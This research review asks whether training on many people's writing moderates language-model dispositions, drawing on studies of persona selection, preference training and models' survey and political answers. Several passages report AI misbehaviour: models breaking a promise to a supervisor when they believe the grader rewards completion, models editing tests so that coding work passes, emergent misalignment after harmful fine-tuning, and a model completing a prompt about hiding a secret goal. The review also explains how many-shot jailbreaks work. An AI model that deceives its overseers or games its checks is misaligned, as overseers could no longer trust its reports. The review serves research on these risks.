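A stricter version of the theory holds that fine-tuning only reweights what a model has already learned. Marks and colleagues consider this somewhat too strong, and one of their own experiments shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user said they would flip a coin, then give the model a harmless probability puzzle if it came up heads or ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it came up tails. When the model continued the user's text, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the base model typically gave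 each outcome about 50%. A model that was only predicting text would not favor heads this way. One explanation the researchers offer is that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes.

### Do real models update like this?

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the Bayesian account on a small, post-trained Llama model. They gave it a prompt with up to 128 questions about whether it would make a given statement, each followed by the yes or no answer that, for example, a psychopath would give. Then they asked it a new question of the same kind.

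The psychopathic answers followed an S-shaped curve as the examples accumulated, with little change at first, then a rapid switch, then a plateau, much as in the middle column of the table above. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a formula that adds accumulated evidence to the log of the starting odds. Its predictions for data left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's answers, averaged over five personas.

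The formula also discounts evidence, so twice as many examples count for less than twice as much. If N cruel sentences counted as only √N sentences, the worked example would need four to reach even odds and nine to reach 91%.

This is good evidence that prompts can switch a model between characters, at least in its questionnaire answers. But the test questions closely resembled the examples, so the model may have learned only how to fill in this questionnaire. And Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to what they do.

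### How often the evidence turns up

Someone who thinks that pooling moderates dispositions can accept all this and reply that ordinary prompts rarely contain such evidence, since most people ask for things like a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. Extreme characters are also rare, and Shanahan and colleagues say that only a tiny subset of characters has a probability significantly above zero at any time.

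Ordinary text even makes the cruel character less likely. In the worked example, 98% of a mild writer's sentences are not cruel, compared with 80% of a cruel writer's, so each ordinary sentence multiplies the odds that the writer is cruel by about 0.82. After twenty such sentences, the probability falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,700.

Post-training strengthens this reply. Kang and colleagues argue that it gives a chatbot a consistent voice, so that its personality largely stops depending on the context. Context must still have some effect, because the Llama model that gave psychopathic answers had been post-trained.

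The reply is convincing about typical conversations but less so about rare ones. At 1 in 5,700, a million conversations would still include about 175 with a cruel writer. Users can also deliberately supply evidence for the cruel character, which is how Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks. These prompts show a chatbot a long series of answers to harmful requests until it answers one itself.

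Extreme characters are also common in some parts of the pool. The Assistant is an AI, and fictional AIs include HAL 9000 and the Terminator. If a fifth of fictional AIs were villains, a single sentence that villains were ten times as likely as other AIs to say would raise the probability that the speaker was a villain from 20% to 71%. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished thought about hiding its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal.

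### Fine-tuning as evidence

The best answer to the moderates is that fine-tuning supplies the missing evidence through many examples, which don't have to be blatant. If a cruel character were only 1% more likely than a mild one to produce each example, about 1,400 examples would raise the cruel character from one-in-a-million odds to even odds. Fine-tuning also changes the model's parameters, so the shift carries over to later conversations with innocent prompts.

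In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked them open-ended questions on other subjects. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were misaligned, meaning roughly that they were hostile to human interests, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good answers from the same fields. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow harmful training leads to broad harmful behaviour.

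Selection predicts the direction of this result but not its size. By the arithmetic above, 5,400 such examples should have made the harmful character almost certain. Repeated evidence may count for less in fine-tuning, as it seems to in prompts, or the examples may also fit other characters, such as an incompetent one.

It also seems to matter whose behaviour the data show. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the internal features behind the misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same content did. One explanation, based on the persona selection model, is that an answer given in the Assistant's place is evidence about the Assistant, while a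 story about a tyrant is not. The machine-written phrasing may also have contributed.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play different characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality as 100 different people, on a scale from 0 to 5. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 73% of its answers, up from 19%, and repeated answers by the same character became less consistent. If fine-tuning had changed only the default character, the model should have played the others as before.

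Fine-tuning itself caused some of this, since GPT-4o's share of extreme answers also rose to 48% after training on secure code. On a personality questionnaire, however, secure code barely changed the share (27%, compared with 30% originally), while insecure code raised it to 60%. So the harmful data had a separate effect of making every character's answers cruder, which reweighting the Assistant does not explain.

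### What each view predicts

Under both views, a large dataset from one source would move a model most of the way towards that source on the subjects the data cover. The views differ on the data's effect on other subjects, how the change happens, and what ordinary data can do.

| Test | If pooling moderates | If context selects |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually adding harmful examples | A steady shift | Little change, then a rapid switch |
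| Subjects the data don't cover | Answers stay near the pool's average | Answers get worse wherever the same character would behave badly |
| Many answers from one fine-tuned model | Most are slightly worse | Some are very bad and many are normal |
| Same harmful answers, but at the user's request | The same harm | Much less harm elsewhere |
| Adding ordinary examples | Harm falls in proportion | Harm falls only where the ordinary examples count against the harmful character |

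The insecure-code experiments favour selection in the fourth row. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) supports it in the second, with a complication. The researchers fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users in one field, then measured how often each behaviour appeared in others. They converted the rates to a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the two rates for each pair of fields fell close to a single line across models and most training settings. Flattery learned on legal questions appeared about as often in other fields. Unsafe advice spread less, and less still when the researchers trained only the last three layers of the network, even where the models had learned it well. So a model can learn bad behaviour in one field without its whole character changing.

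The last row of the table needs the most careful test. In the worked example, about eleven ordinary sentences cancel one cruel one, so with enough ordinary data the mild character should return on either view. But the pool also includes people who are pleasant to nearly everyone and cruel in one setting, like a violent father whom the neighbours find charming. If all the harmful examples are about code and all the ordinary ones are about other things, a character like his fits the whole dataset, and more ordinary examples would not rule it out. The model would then behave well on ordinary questions and badly on prompts that resemble the harmful data. Researchers call this conditional misalignment, and a test with only ordinary questions would miss it.

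## The view that later training decides, whatever the pool

The averaging and selection views both trace a model's dispositions to the text it learned to predict. On a third view, that text only supplies possible dispositions, and post-training determines which ones users meet. Developers do try to shape dispositions at this stage. For example, Anthropic added "character training" to Claude 3's post-training to develop traits like curiosity and open-mindedness, according to its announcement, which the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* quotes.

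Post-training has also become a large part of training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining on balance. For example, Reflection pretrained its model Beam on 6,144 processors for under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors for another four weeks.

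If this view is right, a model trained on a pool of mild writing will not necessarily have mild dispositions. Post-training could even make it more extreme in some trait than anyone whose writing is in the pool.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong disposition

Preference training is the kind of post-training that most obviously involves many people. Lambert treats the version behind InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, as the standard one. Developers first fine-tune the base model on answers that people wrote as demonstrations. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that raters tend to choose. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly.

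The reward model usually rests on the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b is

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

where r is an answer's score. If 60% of raters prefer a, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or 0.405. The gap would be the same if every single rater wavered and chose a 60% of the time, because the reward model has no record of who chose what.

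Under the usual penalty for straying from the model's earlier behaviour, the best possible result of the last step is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability before this step, ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. Dividing the gap of 0.405 by β = 0.1 gives 4.05, and exp(4.05) is about 58. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the majority's answer is now about 58 times as likely as the other, so the model gives it about 98% of the time.

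| Raters who prefer an answer | Model gives it, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

The model reproduces the raters' disagreement when β = 1, but when β = 0.1 it almost always gives the response that most raters prefer, even if the majority is modest.

This is how a model could end up more extreme than anyone in the pool. If raters preferred flattering answers by 60 to 40 on every subject, the trained model would flatter at 98% of opportunities, which hardly anyone does with every person they meet. A slight preference for patience could likewise make a model more consistently patient than any human. Real training may stop well short of the formula's result, but it pushes in that direction. It also makes a model's answers to the same question more alike, which fits the uniform answers that Taubenfeld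 and colleagues found.

### Whose preferences count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when raters want different things, a reward model learns to rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, and a reward model flexible enough to learn any set of scores.

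Borda count does not always pick the majority's favourite. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other answers. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward. No rater ranks B last, while 40% rank A last.

Pooling raters can therefore have a moderating effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda count typically gives very strong likes and dislikes less weight than averaging people's utilities would, and they point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. But those people may also have the most at stake. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the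 Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of raters preferred answers that left it out, a model trained with β = 0.1 would mention the grant in about one answer in a million, however badly the other 20% needed it.

So pooling settles on a compromise, and the optimisation that follows makes the model stick to it almost without exception.

Pooling can also hide a conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of the prompts, one trained on harmlessness alone for 4%, and one trained on both for 25%. To reduce this problem, they estimate a range of scores for each answer and judge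 the answer by the low end. This penalises answers that some raters would love and others would hate. The best version of this method cut the 25% to 13% and made the reward model only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. They did not test chatbots trained with these reward models.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accepts the theorem and treats preference training as a voting rule with known flaws. It also relays Dai and Fleisig's (2024) objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can write endless variations on an answer and keeps changing while the raters are at work. This matters in practice, since A would have won in the example above if raters had never seen C. Which answers they see depends on what the model already tends to write, so the pretraining text still has some influence on the vote.

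### Traits that nobody asked for

Post-training can also strengthen traits that no rater or grader is scoring. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that says a trait spreads to the extent that it correlates with reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of reproductive success.

Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and that confident answers are correct 60% of the time and the rest 40% of the time. If each round of training teaches the model to imitate only its correct answers, 60% of its answers will sound confident after one round. After ten rounds at the same accuracy, 98% will, although the grader never checked for confidence. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found, as the equation predicts, that traits positively correlated with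 reward rose and negatively correlated traits fell.

The results of later training still depend partly on the pool, because training cannot make a trait more or less common if none of the model's outputs display it. In the formula for preference training, an answer whose starting probability, π_ref, is zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Very rare answers can also be missed in practice. An answer that starts at one in a million would reach 99.97% if 90% of raters preferred it to the usual one and β were 0.1, but a training run that samples 100,000 answers will probably never produce it. This dependence is weaker with a huge pool, because a model that has learned to write as millions of different people lacks very few dispositions entirely.

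*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can greatly change a model's persona even when nobody specifies what to reward. Zhong had a small Qwen model from Alibaba score its own answers from 0 to 9, without giving it any criteria, and used those scores as the reward. Zhong did this sixty times, starting from the same model with different random seeds. One of the trained models professed love for the universe, another became a Party loyalist, and another wrote hyphenated word salad. The original model always denied having feelings, while many of the trained ones claimed to have them, though some of those said yes to almost anything.

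Zhong calls this a toy project, and real graders are less arbitrary than a model grading its own work. Still, these runs seem to differ far more than the seeds Fraser and colleagues compared in ordinary fine-tuning. All sixty models shared the same pool of training data, but it did not keep them moderate or even similar.

### Ruthlessness by default

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, expects later training to make AI ruthless. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, and will not care whether anyone lives or dies, unless someone invents a way to prevent this.

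Byrnes argues that nobody founds a company or a new science by acting at random, so an AI that did such things would need some way of finding the right actions. Byrnes thinks it could do so only by imitating skilled people, or by having goals for the future and searching for actions that achieve them. Byrnes claims that today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation during pretraining, and that they are not ruthless because the people they imitate are not.

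An AI that searches for effective actions has no such built-in restraint. If its goal is for people to be happy, it could drug them. If its training penalises lying, it may learn that getting caught lying is bad. Human brains also learn from reward and plan ahead, but evolution gave people social instincts as well. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to give an AI the equivalent.

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to explain why developers couldn't just stick to imitation. Someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position invented writing, science and industry without outside teachers. For the models to do the same, some mechanism would have to determine which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks that over such a long time it would have to be based on whether the ideas achieve goals. The influence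 of the pretraining text would gradually fade, and so would the mildness that came from the pool.

The premise about today's models is open to doubt. A commenter on the essay objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, and Lambert's estimate supports this. However, a method's share of computing power may differ from its share of a model's abilities. If reinforcement learning does now provide much of what models can do, Byrnes's argument implies that they should already be getting more ruthless.

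The same commenter made a better objection: people invent things by pursuing goals, and their social instincts restrain them as they do, so a sufficiently good imitator of people would copy both the inventiveness and the restraint. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe before and after he spends a month studying a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between, at least when the subject is missing from its training data. They disagree mainly about whether this is a permanent limit of imitation or a weakness of current models. The commenter was deliberately arguing the optimists' side, but personally thought that developers would probably make ruthless systems by accident.

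Another answer to Byrnes is that developers can reward good character directly. Davidson also expects AI to be nicer than people for this reason. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness to a realistic run of reinforcement learning. They report that the model improved on dozens of evaluations, including tests of deception and harmful advice, even when the added training covered only one field. The model also became harder to steer towards harm.

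This result counts against the claim that reinforcement learning makes present models ruthless by default, since here it had the opposite effect. It does not show whether such a model values truthfulness for its own sake or is truthful because that earns reward. Both motives produce the same behaviour until the model expects something other than truthfulness to be rewarded.

### Siding with the grader

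Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created that situation in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the two are reversed. Neither set of documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

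Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that took its developers' side would do the opposite and break the promise more often when leadership wanted the task done. The late checkpoint was also more honest than the early one under one belief and far less honest under the other. Such a model has no stable disposition toward honesty or dishonesty, but it tends more consistently to do what it thinks the grader wants.

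The same trend appeared in choices with no moral weight, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership and a fictional EU law, though the rise was unclear on some tasks. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed much less over training. Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Switching the grader's supposed preference on one feature of coding style shifted this model's behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

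All the evidence of a rise over training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. That run also lacked safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous blogger vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This null result is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had warned that one on a new model could mean that the documents had not worked. Even so, it gives some reason to doubt that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

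Højmark and colleagues also did not test people, so it is unclear how extreme the late checkpoint is by human standards. Many students, too, write what they think the examiner wants to read.

### Varied tasks and varied people

Training on many kinds of task may not moderate a model, even if training on many people's data does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework, by Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, for the pressures that make traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in the toy model analysed in the post *Physics of RL*, even a very rare habit of reasoning about reward can come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

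An invented example shows why. A model trains on 1,000 tasks, split equally among a number of environments, which are types of task with their own scoring. Each environment has a trick that works only there, and each task in that environment multiplies the trick's weight by 1.02. A slower strategy, working out what the grader rewards, works in every environment, but each task multiplies its weight by only 1.01. This strategy starts with a thousandth of each trick's weight.

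| Environments | Growth of each trick | Growth of reward-seeking | Final odds of reward-seeking against a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 million times | 21,000 times | 1 to 19 million |
| 10 | 7.2 times | 21,000 times | 3 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.2 times | 21,000 times | 17 to 1 |

The total amount of training is the same in every row. When the tasks are more varied, the model practices each trick on fewer of them, but it still practices reward-seeking on all 1,000.

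But doing what the developers intend also works in every environment if the graders are accurate, so variety gives reward-seeking no advantage over that motive. Reward-seeking gains its advantage from tasks where the grader rewards something the developers did not want. If the example included 20 such tasks, and following the developers' intentions gained nothing on them, reward-seeking would grow only 1.2 times as much as the intended motive. With 200, it would grow about seven times as much. When the graders are nearly always right, the outcome depends mostly on which motive started with more weight, and that depends partly on the pretraining text.

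Graders make mistakes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely do things nobody intended in order to score well, such as writing the expected test results into their code, though not yet very coherently. *Fitness-Seekers*, also from Redwood, nevertheless describes it as far from certain that motives of this kind will take over. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that a model can earn the reward while following instructions.

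Variety among people can make a model more ordinary, while variety among tasks can make it more single-minded than most of those people. If some raters love jokes and others hate them, their choices largely cancel out, and training pushes the model towards the tastes that most raters share. Variety among tasks cancels out the tricks peculiar to each task and pushes the model towards whatever works on all of them. If automatic graders score every task, that includes aiming for a high score from the grader.

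*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) offers a way to compare human judges with automatic ones by treating the copies of an AI system as a population under selection. In one example, each copy either sends a document or withholds it, and copies that chose what people did not want leave no successors. In the simplest case, if people want the document sent 60% of the time, the population grows fastest in the long run when 60% of the copies send it. If every copy sent it, the population would die out the first time people wanted it withheld. An automatic scorer that always rewards sending the document favours a population that always sends it. Human inconsistency preserves a mixture here, whereas preference training with β = 0.1 would turn the same 60% into 98%.

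Using varied raters may not make a model less extreme if it can tell them apart. Telling each person what they want to hear works on nearly everyone, so this strategy is as general across people as reward-seeking is across tasks. If a model can guess a rater's politics from the wording of a question, adding raters with different politics gives it more practice at flattery.

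## How a model's spread and centre compare with people's

If pretraining blends the people who wrote the training data, a base model's answers should already vary less than people's do. If pretraining preserves the differences between them, a base model's answers should vary about as much as people's, and any narrowing should happen after pretraining. Researchers can test this by giving models at different stages of training surveys that people have taken.

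### Simulated survey respondents

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, ran this test on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about family, religion, politics and morals. A model was given a roughly 60-word description of a real respondent and predicted that person's answer to a question. The description covered the respondent's age, sex, country and religion, how traditional their values were, and how much they trusted others. The test included 10,000 predictions across twelve countries and six questions.

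The main measure, the dispersion ratio, is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers. Ziaei calculated it for each question in each country and then averaged the results. For Kenya, a ratio of 1 would mean the simulated Kenyans differ from each other as much as real Kenyans do, and 0 would mean they all give the same answer. Each model always gave its most likely answer, so the spread comes from differences between the people it simulated, not from variation between repeated answers.

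Five of the models come from the same base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The Allen Institute for AI turned it into a chatbot called Tulu 3 in three stages, and Ziaei fine-tuned the second-stage version on 100,000 survey answers to other questions.

| Model | Exactly right | Dispersion ratio | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
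| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained version, fine-tuned on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The base model's answers varied more than people's. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers to users' requests, halved the ratio of the model's spread to people's and barely improved the accuracy of its predictions. Fine-tuning on survey answers did improve accuracy, but it narrowed the spread further. The ratio fell to 0.11 for Nigeria, where the model predicted nearly the same answers for all 660 people, while for Britain it was 0.87.

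All five models learned from the same pretraining text, but the base model's answers were not uniform, so pooling that text does not explain the uniform answers. The gap between Western and other countries also appeared only after supervised fine-tuning. The other chatbots in the study, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had ratios between 0.58 and 0.87.

However, Ziaei instructed the chatbots to answer as the person described would, whereas the base model got a form to complete because it has no chat format. This difference in prompts may explain some of the drop from 1.22 to 0.59.

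A high ratio can also come from noise. Someone who answered a ten-point question at random would have a standard deviation of 2.87. Kenyans' survey answers on whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife had a standard deviation of 2.95, so random answers would get a nearly perfect ratio of 0.97. The base model did make larger errors than the Tulu models, averaging 1.12 points compared with 0.93 after supervised fine-tuning. Yet the overall distribution of its answers was closer to people's than that of any other model, which would be surprising if the answers were mostly noise. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its survey experiments on people and models, base models often gave invalid answers and their valid ones were brittle, while instruction-tuned models varied less than people.

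### How narrow a good guess should be

A dispersion ratio below 1 can result from sensible guessing, because a good guesser with only sixty words about a person would move each guess towards the average for similar people. Ziaei compared survey respondents whose descriptions were identical apart from small differences in age, and estimated that the best possible average-based guesses from such descriptions would have a ratio of only about 0.31.

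By this standard, the survey-trained model's ratio of 0.50 is not especially low. Its ratios for the Western countries were about twice what such a guesser would get. Its ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were lower than a guesser's, so its answers there missed differences that the descriptions supported. The base model's ratio of 1.22 looks too high by the same standard. It also gave a single answer per person, so this much variation suggests that its answers shifted too much with details in the descriptions.

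Ordinary statistical methods narrow answers too. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), a random forest, which is a standard prediction method and not a language model, scored 0.72 on a similar ratio, while the language models scored between 0.67 and 0.85. The study also tested models with their safety refusals disabled. One became slightly more varied, from 0.85 to 0.90, and another became much less varied, from 0.67 to 0.45, so the narrowing is hard to attribute to safety training in general.

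So the base model's result is good evidence that pretraining does not make answers uniform, but weak evidence that it reproduces human variety faithfully.

### Which later training narrows the answers

Other comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions give similar results. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked three such pairs 59 economics questions from a Pew Research Center survey. The models answered in their own words, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. In every comparison, the base model's answers were distributed more like Americans' answers than the post-trained model's were. But on one of the two measures of error, the base models did better than an equal split between the options in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

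The researchers also had the models play members of six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. The base models shrank the differences between the groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. A chatbot can therefore make Republicans too similar to each other and still exaggerate how much they differ from Democrats. Someone who asked it to play a partisan would probably get a caricature, contrary to the averaging argument.

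Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined the stages of post-training separately in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from every stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They measured the spread between samples from one model and did not compare it with the spread between people.

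| Version of Olmo 3 | Lost in supervised fine-tuning | Lost in preference training | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | 62% | 4% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

All figures are shares of the base model's variety. Supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety in the first two versions, as it did in Tulu, where preference training restored a little. This counts against the idea that preference training causes most of the loss by turning slight majorities into near-certainties.

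Karouzos and colleagues favour an explanation based on the training data. Just two other models wrote the supervised examples for Think, whereas those for Instruct came from more sources. Instruct was built on the already narrowed Think checkpoint, and the broader data restored some of the lost variety. If they are right, a model that had learned from millions of writers lost most of its variety by imitating two other models. Its answers became more uniform, but that doesn't show whether they became more or less extreme.

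Later training on the right data can also widen the spread. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, asked four small chatbots to answer three large surveys as members of particular demographic groups. For three of the chatbots, two answers to the same question matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two real members of the group. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 human answers or more, all four came within 10% of the human rate on every survey. The fourth had started close to that rate, and small amounts of human data at first made its answers much more uniform.

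This seems to contradict Ziaei, who fine-tuned on far more answers and got a narrower spread. The training method probably explains much of the difference. Skobelev and colleagues trained their models to predict people's answers, and a model does best at this when its probabilities match the share of people who gave each answer. Ziaei's large model was instead trained to favour each respondent's real answer over somebody else's. It ended up giving its top answers such high probability that picking answers partly at random changed only 3.7% of them.

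Ziaei also rewarded a smaller model for each answer according to how common that answer was in the respondent's country. The dispersion ratio fell from about 0.7 to 0.21, because always giving the most common answer maximises the reward.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve variety by training base models on more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, including the opinions of particular people. One test was to predict a person's answers to the World Values Survey from that person's other answers. They measured calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the error was 0.015 in the base model, 0.223 in Google's post-trained version and 0.006 in the version Sorensen and colleagues trained.

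Post-trained models also retain information about how much people disagree, though by default they don't use it when answering. When Ziaei asked GPT-4o to state how likely each answer was, and then drew answers from those probabilities, the ratio rose from 0.61 to 1.34, but the predictions became much less accurate. Grief-Albert and colleagues likewise found that post-trained models were usually better than base models at estimating what share of people would give each answer.

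### Newer and larger comparisons

Earlier studies also found that chatbots' answers were narrow. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested small models on questions such as which colour goes with a word. Preference-trained models generally gave less varied answers than similar models without that training, and no model's answers were as varied as people's. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a larger study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that the preferences of 21 models varied significantly less than those of 15,000 people in five countries.

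Better models still give less varied answers than people do. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had models play hundreds of citizens answering questions about environmental policy. On a question that asked for two of nine options, GPT-6-sol gave the same pair 46.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% for people. People used all 36 possible pairs, while GPT-6-sol used 19 and the older GPT-4.1-mini used 11.

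### Uniform advice and moderate advice

Chatbots give advice more commonly than they play survey respondents, and Taubenfeld and colleagues measured how much models' advice varied in their 2,262 dilemmas. They defined agreement as the share of answers that favour the more popular of the two courses, so it runs from 50% to 100%. In dilemmas where the ten human raters were evenly split, agreement among repeated answers from one model averaged more than 91%. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten different models, agreement was still at least 83%.

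Chance alone produces some agreement. If ten people each flipped a coin, the more common result would make up 62% of the flips on average. Agreement of 83% means that typically eight or nine of the ten models gave the same advice on a question that divided people evenly. A user who asks a second model for advice will therefore usually get the same answer.

The instructions contributed to this, because Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to recommend exactly one course in at most two sentences. Without that instruction, most of the models hedged. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot might well describe both options and leave the choice to the user. The raters were mostly from the United States and Britain, so they don't represent people in general.

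Advice can be uniform without being moderate. In one dilemma, a user had five minutes left to book a trip to Iceland in a flash sale and had not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten raters preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking. In another, nine in ten raters thought that a manager who was frightened of layoffs should hide the fear from an anxious team, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it.

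On dilemmas where at least 80% but fewer than 90% of raters agreed, small models often did little better than chance, and even some of the best models favoured the opposite course 15–20% of the time. An individual rater would also be in the minority in 10–20% of such dilemmas, so the best models are about as unconventional as an ordinary person. But a popular chatbot's unusual opinions reach far more people than one rater's do.

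A model's uniform answers add up to an extreme disposition only if they mostly lean the same way. Suppose a model faces 100 dilemmas between a cautious and a bold course and always recommends what most people would choose. If 55% of people prefer caution in every dilemma, the average person chooses caution 55 times and the model 100 times, which makes it more cautious than almost anyone. If 55% prefer caution in half of the dilemmas and boldness in the other half, the average person and the model both choose caution 50 times, so the model is no more cautious than average even though its answers are just as uniform.

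### The political centre

Political opinions are the best-studied test of where models' centre lies. Studies usually find that chatbots lean left, but not very far. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-play on a scale from -100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, and the eighth, Grok, leaned slightly to the right. Without human scores on the same scale, it is unclear how many people are further from the middle than the models.

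Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared 66 models' answers to 67 policy questions with those of 184 members of the lower house of the Swiss parliament, drawn from the six main parties. The questions came from Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. All the models landed in a small region to the left of the parliament's centre, closest on average to two centrist parties, the Green Liberals and Die Mitte. Leading models from different families agreed with each other more than politicians in the same party did (92.3% compared with 88.6%).

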